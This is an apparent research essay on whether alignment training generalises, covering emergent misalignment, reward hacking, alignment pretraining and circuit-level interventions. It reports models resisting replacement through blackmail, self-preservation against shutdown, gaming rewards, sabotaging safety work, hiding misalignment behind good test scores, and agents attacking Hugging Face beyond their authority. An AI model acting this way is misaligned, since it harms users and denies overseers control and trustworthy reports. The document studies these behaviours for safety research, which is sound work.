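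A sudden gain in a narrow capability could lead to a sharp left turn, though it wouldn't be one itself, because a sharp left turn needs broad capability. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that while improving its benchmark scores, a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates the system's weights during use. That would resemble the mechanisms Krakovna and colleagues proposed, in which most learning happens outside the developers' training.

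### Why gradual progress could still be too fast

Alignment work takes time, so AI capabilities can outpace it even if they grow at a steady exponential rate. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, in the year a research team might spend developing an alignment method, the tasks that the newest models can handle would become eight times as long. The method would still work if it carried over to more capable models, but if it needed adjusting for each generation, it might always be late.

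AI help could widen the gap between capabilities and alignment. If AI speeds up research most where results are easy to check, it should help more with making a program faster than with finding out whether a model is honest for the right reasons. AI could still be very useful for alignment research, for example by running experiments, but people would have to judge more of the results themselves.

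Bad behaviour could also appear suddenly even if capability improves gradually. Suppose a system would rather avoid being shut down, but could do so only by getting ten steps right. At 70% reliability per step, it would succeed less than 3% of the time, so it would have little reason to try. At 95%, it would succeed about 60% of the time. Its developers might see it cooperate perfectly until late in this improvement, as OpenMind did in Soares's story. Testing each skill separately would show them that the system was becoming able to resist shutdown, but they would also need to know whether it would want to.

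## How far does alignment training generalise in models tested so far?

Researchers can test how far alignment training generalises by training a model to behave a certain way in one setting, then measuring what it does in others. They have done this with both good and bad behaviour.

### Narrow training that made models broadly worse

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

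The model in the original study still gave mostly harmless answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect isn't specific to code. The OpenAI researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then tested them on 44 questions likely to reveal misaligned behaviour. Only the models trained on wrong answers became significantly misaligned, and this happened in every field. When asked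 for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because people are less likely to notice subtle errors.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so they infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents something like it. They found some evidence for this in GPT-4o, where one internal feature corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening that feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

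The training examples fit at least two lessons. A model could learn to give bad advice about cars, or to act as a malicious character who would do so among other things. CoinRun had the same kind of ambiguity, and here models often learned the broader lesson.

The misalignment was also easy to reverse. In a model trained on insecure code, fine-tuning on 200 benign examples suppressed it completely. This suggests that neither the good nor the bad behaviour was firmly established. However, suppressing misalignment may not remove it. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which models passed standard tests after some remedies but still misbehaved when certain cues appeared.

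### How common is emergent misalignment?

Later work suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 openly available models on insecure code, and compared them with copies trained on secure code to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. In their main test, models completed 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

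GPT-4o showed the effect again. The researchers trained each open model twice with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned both times, and three others did so once. The size of the effect correlated with model size (r = 0.67).

It would be a bad sign for more capable systems if larger models generalised bad behaviour more readily, but the apparent threshold at 200 billion parameters may partly be noise. On a scale from 0 to 10, training on insecure code made Llama-3.1-70B worse by 0.99 and 2.06 points in its two runs, and Qwen3-235B worse by 1.02 and 1.21 points. Llama-3.1-70B, the smaller model, worsened more on average, but only Qwen3-235B's changes were statistically significant in both runs.

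The models learned most of the skill before their alignment clearly worsened. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, before any clear decline. Across the seven runs with a statistically significant decline in alignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the skill by the last checkpoint before the decline appeared. Stopping training at that checkpoint would avoid most of the decline, although a change too small to reach statistical significance could still matter.

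In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, looking for one that would fit the narrow data just as well without making the model broadly misaligned. They found no strong examples of better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is compatible with the success of early stopping, which ends training before the model fits the data as closely as it could.

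Mixing ordinary data into harmful training data may also limit how far misalignment generalises. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two small models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports, with ordinary chat making up half of each dataset. Only one of the six resulting models became significantly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

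Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly identical overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They took the 3,202 test items from existing benchmarks and excluded any from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on good answers to the same prompts, and these showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. Because models with similar rates misbehaved so differently, emergent misalignment probably doesn't depend on a single mechanism inside a model, even if a single feature strongly influences it in GPT-4o.

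### Reward hacking in production training

All these datasets were deliberately bad. Developers are more likely to cause misalignment by accident, through reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task properly. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in November 2025, using the company's production reinforcement learning. They trained models first on documents about reward hacks, then on tasks where such hacks worked.

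*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarises the main result, which is that the models reliably learned to exploit the reward and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. Inoculation prompting, which means asking for the flawed behaviour during training, reduced this spread.

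The study comes close to testing Bushnaq's argument that flawed rewards will often instil the wrong goals. Nobody rewarded sabotage, but it appeared together with the hacks that the flawed rewards favoured. We can't estimate from the study how often this would happen by accident, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks and chose tasks where they worked.

Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they studied reward hacking on real coding tasks. They saw no broad misalignment, but deception and sabotage of oversight increased. The two teams used different models and tasks, and Anthropic had given its models information about the hacks beforehand, so we don't know which difference mattered most.

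### Teaching models about good behaviour before fine-tuning

Good behaviour might spread in the same way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most of this text. For two others, they kept it and added synthetic articles and stories, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems made good choices in the text added for one model and bad choices in the text added for the other.

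They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for goals such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown:

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices on questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

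Choosing at random would give 50%, so the unchanged model had little overall preference for the aligned action. Training on the stories of good AI created a strong preference, which carried over to questions the stories had not been written for. It also lasted through fine-tuning on chat and safety data. When the models were then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unchanged model. But training on the stories lowered average capability scores by two to four points and did not protect the model from emergent misalignment.

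A test on a more capable model gave less encouraging results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final rounds of training, the researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about bad AI. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then had further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, including reinforcement learning, but no safety training.

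On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most of the more varied chat tests, the copy that had read about good AI and the copy that had read about bad AI scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On a test of sustained concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about bad AI did better than the one that had read about good AI. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

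OpenAI suggests that either kind of story may make misalignment more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. In a similarly odd result, Tice and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, their model trained on extra stories of bad AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unchanged model.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both found an effect on questions close to the stories. OpenAI found none on agent tests, but Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for those tests. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference. Tice and colleagues got almost the same benefit from adding just 500 million tokens of good stories at the end of pretraining as from adding them throughout, and that is not much more than OpenAI used. The later training may matter more, since OpenAI's models learned by reinforcement on reasoning tasks, whereas Tice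 and colleagues' models learned from example answers and preferences between answers.

### Explaining the reasons for good behaviour

Documents may have more influence when they explain behaviour that later training demonstrates. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred affordable art, clothes and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The cheese examples fit both values, so the documents determined how each copy generalised from them.

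Li and colleagues then tried a harder case, where a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing something harmful. They trained models on documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, then on simple conversations that followed the same principles. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. But with far more of this fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero without the documents, so the documents may add little for models that get extensive later training.

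*Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, also found that including reasons in the training data helped reduce such behaviour. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses included more reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

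A dataset less similar to the tests worked even better for its size. In this dataset, the user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Three million tokens of it reduced misalignment as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader alignment assessment.

Training a model on near-copies of a test can make its score on that test misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from this training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test could have made the same mistake as OpenMind in Soares's story.

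Kutasov and colleagues also lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training models on stories of well-behaved AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. In a related experiment, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas the effect of OpenAI's stories on realistic tests did not. But the reinforcement learning in the constitution experiment targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's rewarded success at tasks such as mathematics and coding. The benefit might not last through a long period of training aimed only at capability. A later Anthropic project on automating alignment training did not test whether its gains survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

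### Rewarding beneficial behaviour

The broadest gains came from rewarding good behaviour directly. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. They rewarded the model for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. In one conversation, a user wanted to update the software on 620 working robots just to make their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer would limit the update to a few robots that were charging.

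Compared with a model that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone, the new model did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside its training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

Another run's special data consisted only of medical conversations, but results still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding problems that can be passed only by cheating, the model's alignment score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain that still leaves a lot of cheating.

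The researchers checked several other explanations for the gains. Using the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on ten representative tests, so the gains came from the rewards and not just the topics. The new model refused more often, in 23.9% of alignment test cases compared with 13.2% for the usual model, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only cases that neither model refused. Its average gain was much smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 tests drawn from real use, so the overall average may overstate how much users would benefit.

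The new model also seemed to resist emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered its score on a broad misalignment test by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The beneficial rewards may not have caused the difference, because any long period of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change.

OpenAI's stories and rewards may have had such different effects because the stories described how fictional AI systems behave, while the rewards changed how the model itself answered people.

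Alignment may not be a single trait, even if training can improve it broadly. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between tests. This is higher than chance would produce, but a good result on one test is still weak evidence of a good result on another.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

Frontier models still fail some alignment tests when they act as agents, despite safety training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios in which models sabotaged code or assisted fraud.

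In 2026, agents also exceeded their authority outside such scenarios. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

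These cases show that alignment training does not yet reliably keep capable agents within the limits set for them, but they don't show why it failed. A gain in capability might have undermined restraint that worked in earlier models, or the training might never have covered such situations well. A controlled comparison could separate these explanations, but these cases were accidents and had no control group.

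### What the results mean for the sharp left turn

None of the training experiments included a large jump in capability. Fine-tuning on insecure code changed how GPT-4o behaved without making it far more capable, and the experiments with stories and rewards used models whose ability stayed roughly fixed. The experiments therefore test some of the assumptions behind the predicted sharp left turn, but they can't directly test whether alignment would survive such a jump.

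People who expect a sharp left turn can cite emergent misalignment as evidence that models learn things nobody intended to teach them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as evidence that good scores can mislead developers. The successes needn't change their minds, because Soares expected such improvements before the turn.

Sceptics can reply that good behaviour spread as well, even from medical conversations to coding. The results also fit Pope's emphasis on training data, since models became better or worse depending on the data, and different explanations led to different values in the cheese experiment.

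The sceptics' account fits current training better. Alignment has often generalised to unfamiliar tests, and developers have found ways to extend it further. But people chose every stage of training in these experiments, while the sharp left turn concerns systems that gain much of their ability through their own learning. A closer test would measure a model's alignment, let it become much more capable without further alignment training, and then measure its alignment again in situations that its new abilities had made possible.

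## Could choosing the circuits determine how a model generalises?

Most of the alignment training described so far judges a model by its outputs. It can't separate two internal solutions that give the same outputs on the training data, even if one of them would behave badly elsewhere. If developers could influence which solution forms, they might be able to choose the one that generalises as they intend. The case for this has four premises:

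1. A network's weights fix its behaviour on every input.
2. Solutions that do equally well in training can behave differently elsewhere.
3. The difference between them lies in structures that people can identify.
4. Developers can make training favour one structure over another at an acceptable cost.

### Weights and behaviour

A language model with weights θ gives each possible next token *y* a probability *p*_θ(*y* | *x*) for an input *x*. Software usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so the same model can answer the same question in different ways. The probabilities depend only on the weights and the input, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines.

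This makes the premise almost true by definition, but also weaker than it seems. The input includes everything in the model's context, such as search results and notes the model wrote earlier. A model with unchanged weights might therefore act very differently after a month of taking notes. Its weights determine how it would respond to any set of notes, but nobody can test every possible set. If a system also updates its own weights as it works, the behaviour developers established in training can change too.

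The premise is also about the network's weights as a whole. A single circuit affects the output only if the rest of the network uses its result.

### Equal scores, different rules

In CoinRun, two goals earned the same reward, but the agents mostly learned the same one. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found that almost identical training runs can produce models that generalise differently. They fine-tuned BERT, an early and fairly small language model, 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

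All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs where a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

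The copies' errors were not all due to chance. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply that the senators helped the managers, but no copy got more than 4% of such passive sentences right. This error must come from something the runs had in common, such as the data or the pretrained model, so training many copies and keeping the best would not have fixed it.

McCoy and colleagues compared the copies' accuracy, not their training losses, which may have differed slightly. They think training could reach any of many equally attractive solutions, and suggest using either models with stronger inductive biases or training data that covers more kinds of sentence.

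Chance may matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of models trained with different random seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smaller models' predictions never did. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that training was highly consistent, with a few outliers, across 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters.

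But models that agree on ordinary text can still disagree elsewhere. On average, any two of the BERT copies gave the same label to 93% of ordinary examples. Chance may also affect how far misalignment spreads in much larger models, since three of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code each became significantly misaligned in only one of its two runs.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a clearer example, in recent models, of good scores hiding a difference. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on helpful, honest and harmless conversations. The more of these conversations they used, the less misaligned the models were on standard tests. But even after the most training on these conversations, the models were still misaligned when given a standing instruction related to coding. A second set of benign data produced the same pattern.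 The standard tests alone might not distinguish such a model from one that had never been misaligned.

### Finding the difference inside a network

Two models that behave differently on the same input must have different weights, but people may not be able to tell which differences matter. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the BERT copies that used syntax and those that treated sentences as unordered collections of words lie in separate "basins". A basin is a region of weight settings with low loss, separated from other such regions by settings with higher loss. The two groups therefore differ systematically, but this doesn't identify which components carry out either rule.

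Circuits could provide that detail, and they are easiest to look for in small networks that do clock arithmetic. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers on a 59-number clock and described two algorithms. The Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had already found, adds angles. The Pizza also places each number at a point on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two points and works out which slices of the disc contain that midpoint. For a given frequency *w*, its score for a possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* is the Clock's score, cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|.

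The extra factor in the Pizza score is close to zero when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, so the midpoint can't be used to tell the sums 8 and 10 apart. Networks work around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of problems right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

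Zhong and colleagues also influenced which algorithm formed by mixing ordinary attention with a fixed pattern that treats all positions alike. Networks tended to learn the Clock when most of their attention was ordinary and the Pizza when most of it was fixed. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they tended to learn the Clock. But all the networks they compared reached 100% accuracy on validation problems, so the experiment changed the mechanism without showing any difference in how the networks generalise.

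Even the difference in mechanism is disputed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied one of the original Clock networks and one of the Pizza networks, grouping the neurons that use the same frequency. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in what these neurons received, and the points formed the disc that was supposed to distinguish Pizza networks. They concluded that both networks use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one abstract algorithm in both, despite differences at a lower level.

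The two sides may partly be describing the networks at different levels of detail. But both could inspect every weight of a tiny network that performs a completely understood task, and they disagreed about whether it contained one algorithm or two. To control generalisation, developers need the description that predicts what a model will do on new inputs. Researchers can't use these networks to find out which description that is, because the networks all give the right answers.

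### Why goals may be harder to find than skills

Researchers can test for an induction head by giving the model a repeated random string and checking where the head attends. They cannot test for a goal with a single input, because a goal shows in the outcomes a model produces across many situations, often by different means.

A goal may also be spread across many components. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found that even a simple skill can be spread this way in very small, two-layer networks. Each training example showed two labelled images, and the network had to label a third from the same class as one of them. The labels changed from one example to the next, so the network had to look back at the earlier images.

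Several of the eight heads in the second layer learned to do this. The strongest reached about 98% accuracy alone, but the network also kept about 98% accuracy without it, because the weaker heads together compensated. The first-layer heads that supplied their information also had backups. Someone who removed the heads one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered much.

A model may not have a single goal to find. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. A language model's apparent goal might likewise be the combined effect of many habits, and developers would then have to control all of them.

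Another difficulty is that one circuit can serve several purposes. A circuit that works out what a user believes would help a model both explain things clearly and deceive the user. Removing it would make the model worse at both. The difference between an honest model and a deceptive one might lie in how the rest of the network uses the circuit, which could involve many small connections.

A circuit's effect also depends on what else is active in the model. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two kinds of induction head working in parallel, one that copies single tokens and another that copies whole words and helps with translation. When the researchers switched off the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Models also contain heads that suppress copying, according to research cited in *Induction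 Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025).

A circuit's apparent role in training may therefore not hold on new inputs. Suppose researchers find a circuit that is active whenever a model accepts correction. It might represent willingness to be corrected, or it might detect that people are watching. If people watched the model throughout training, these two possibilities would look the same.

Wang and colleagues found a feature for a toxic character in GPT-4o, which is some evidence that people can locate more than skills in a model. But a character is a way of behaving and doesn't necessarily involve a fixed aim.

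### What would show that a structure carries a goal?

A version of CoinRun could be a good test. Researchers would train many agents that were equally skilled and earned the same training reward, though some pursued the coin and others the right-hand wall. They would look for a structure that differed between the two groups and use it to predict which goal each agent in a new set had. They would then move the coin to check the predictions.

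Researchers would also need to change the structure in an agent that runs to the wall. If the agent then ran to the coin, while still jumping over enemies as well as before, that would be strong evidence that the structure encoded the goal. If it started falling into lava instead, they would have damaged a skill. Switching off induction heads also damages a skill, since the model gets worse at copying but doesn't competently pursue something else.

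The new goal should persist in unfamiliar levels, including ones where the agent has to reach the coin by a method it never used in training. It should also persist when the agent encounters cues like the coding instruction that brought back misalignment in GPT-4o. Finally, favouring the same structure from the start of a new training run should produce an agent with the intended goal. This matters because a structure that controls behaviour in a finished network may not be one that developers can reliably produce through training.

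None of the circuit experiments in this section meets this standard, because they all concern skills. The test would be much harder to run on a language model, since researchers would have to guess which substitute goals it might have learned and then find situations where those goals conflict with the intended one.

### Interventions during training

Researchers have changed which structures form in small models by intervening in training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) worked with BERT-type models, which learn to fill in missing words. In ordinary training, some attention heads come to focus on grammatically connected words. For example, when the model predicts "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head might attend to "ugly" and another to "builds".

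The researchers promoted or suppressed this structure by adding a term to the loss:

*L* = *L*_prediction + λ Σ γ(*x*_i, *x*_j)

Here γ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically connected words, and the sum covers all such pairs. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 training steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Grammatical attention | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Grammar score | General language score |
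|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made the models worse at grammar, so the structure does matter. But they still scored above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they must have found other ways to do much of the task. Promoting the structure didn't improve grammar and made the models much worse in other respects. Developers who reward a measurable sign of a good structure could likewise get more of the sign without getting more of what they wanted.

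Timing also mattered a lot. While the researchers suppressed the grammatical structure, the models began to improve by another strategy at around step 6,000. If the researchers stopped the suppression well before then, the structure still formed, and sooner than usual. If they waited until the other strategy was established, the structure never formed properly. Stopping while the other strategy was still taking hold produced the worst models. An early, temporary intervention can therefore have a lasting effect on which structure forms, but developers would need to know when to apply it. The small benefit of brief suppression was no longer significant after longer training.

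Singh and colleagues used a more precise method called clamping. Throughout training, they replaced selected activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input) with the ones a working circuit would produce, so the network had to learn only the remaining parts. They used this to divide the induction circuit into three parts. One carries information forward from the previous token, one finds the matching position, and one copies the answer. Learning was abrupt when the parts developed together, but much smoother when they supplied two of the parts and the network learned the third.

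A simplified version of their explanation represents the three parts of a circuit as numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, with the loss ½(1 − *abc*)². Gradient descent increases *a* at a rate proportional to *bc*(1 − *abc*). If all three numbers start at 0.1, this expression is about 0.01, because improving one part hardly helps while the others are weak. If *a* is 0.1 but *b* and *c* are already 1, it is 0.9, so *a* grows about 90 times as fast. Acting on just one part of a circuit might therefore do a lot to encourage or prevent it.

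If researchers prevent a circuit from forming in one place, it may form somewhere else. Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one of the eight second-layer heads active, and whichever head they left active could learn the task, though more slowly. Clamping also requires researchers to know what the finished circuit should compute at each step, and nobody can yet specify that for a goal such as honesty.

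More recent experiments use larger models, though still small by 2026 standards. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) suppressed induction heads in a model with 1 billion parameters. They left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had already appeared together in the text, which excluded 31.7% of tokens from the loss. After 5,000 steps, the model correctly continued repeated random strings only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model that left out the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the effect came from which tokens they left out.

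The new model could still complete patterns like "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", where the answer isn't in the prompt, even though many researchers had thought that a wide range of abilities to learn from a prompt were based on induction heads. At the end of training, it scored 19.5% on 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, the new model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. So removing a circuit can leave abilities that seemed to depend on it. This is useful for removing a single skill without losing others, but it would be a problem if a harmful goal could survive in the same way.

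After 5,000 steps, the new model's loss on held-out text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model. Much of the gap must be because the intervention suppressed copying, as intended. On tokens that copying couldn't predict, the new model's loss was lower than the ordinary model's. Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

Developers can also make a circuit less necessary by building its function into the network. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in component for copying. In a test with random sequences, these models had 4 induction heads outside that component, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better.

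For goals, the effort and lost capability would depend on how well the intended structure performs in training. Pursuing the coin and pursuing the wall earned the same reward in CoinRun, so a slight push towards the coin might have been enough, with almost no loss of capability. But if Bushnaq is right that unintended goals often score better, gradient descent will counteract the push, and developers would have to maintain it throughout training and accept a somewhat less capable model.

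## Can training data be chosen so that one circuit forms rather than another?

Şahin and colleagues suppressed induction heads by leaving some repeated tokens out of the loss. They could write that rule because they already knew what induction heads do and which text encourages them. Nobody knows which training examples encourage a particular goal, so developers would need a way to calculate this. Some researchers are trying to develop one from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe has worked on for more than two decades. It studies how the geometry of the loss (how the loss changes as the weights vary) determines which of several good solutions learning is more likely to reach.

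### Alignment works through data

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that most alignment methods, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by changing the data a model effectively learns from. The data shape the structures that form inside the model, and those structures determine how it behaves in new situations. Developers choose the data and test the behaviour but understand little about how one leads to the other.

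The argument may also explain why capabilities would generalise further than alignment. Fine-tuning can easily undo safety training, which suggests that safety training creates shallow structures. If a model's skills depend on deeper structures, a change in its circumstances could break its alignment but leave its skills intact. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how robust different structures are.

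They also consider the objection that trial and error may be enough, since machine learning has progressed this far with almost no theory of generalisation. They reply that early steam engines also came from trial and error, but engineers needed thermodynamics to run them safely at extreme pressures. The comparison is a good reason to want a theory of generalisation, though it doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right one.

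### How complex is a solution?

Singular learning theory studies Bayesian learning, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability instead of picking one setting. This probability, called the posterior, is higher for settings that predict the training data well. A group of similar settings can have a large share of the probability because its loss is low, or because it contains many settings that work almost equally well.

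The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how quickly the acceptable settings run out as the standard gets stricter. Near a given solution, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Two simple losses with two weights, *u* and *v*, show the difference:

- **Loss *u*² + *v*².** Both weights have to be right. The settings with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1.
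- **Loss (*u* + *v*)².** Only the sum matters, so an error in one weight can cancel an error in the other. The settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. This example comes from Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*.

If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the disc loses 99% of its area and the strip loses only 90%. Both solutions have two weights, but the second needs less precision, so it is simpler in this sense. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the coefficient as a measure of complexity for neural networks. Researchers estimate it by sampling weight settings near the trained ones and measuring how much higher the loss is on average.

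### The trade-off between fit and complexity

For a solution *w* and *n* training examples, the theory gives each solution a score, called its free energy:

*F*(*w*) ≈ *n* *L*(*w*) + λ(*w*) log *n*

Here *L*(*w*) is the average loss, and a lower score means more posterior probability. When two solutions fit the data equally well, the simpler one, with the lower λ, scores lower. When the simpler one fits slightly worse, which solution scores lower depends on the amount of data, because *n* grows much faster than log *n*.

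Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intended solution has λ = 60, while a shortcut has λ = 50 and an average loss that is 0.001 higher. The shortcut scores better as long as 0.001*n* is less than 10 log *n*, which is true up to about 117,000 examples. With more data, the intended solution scores better.

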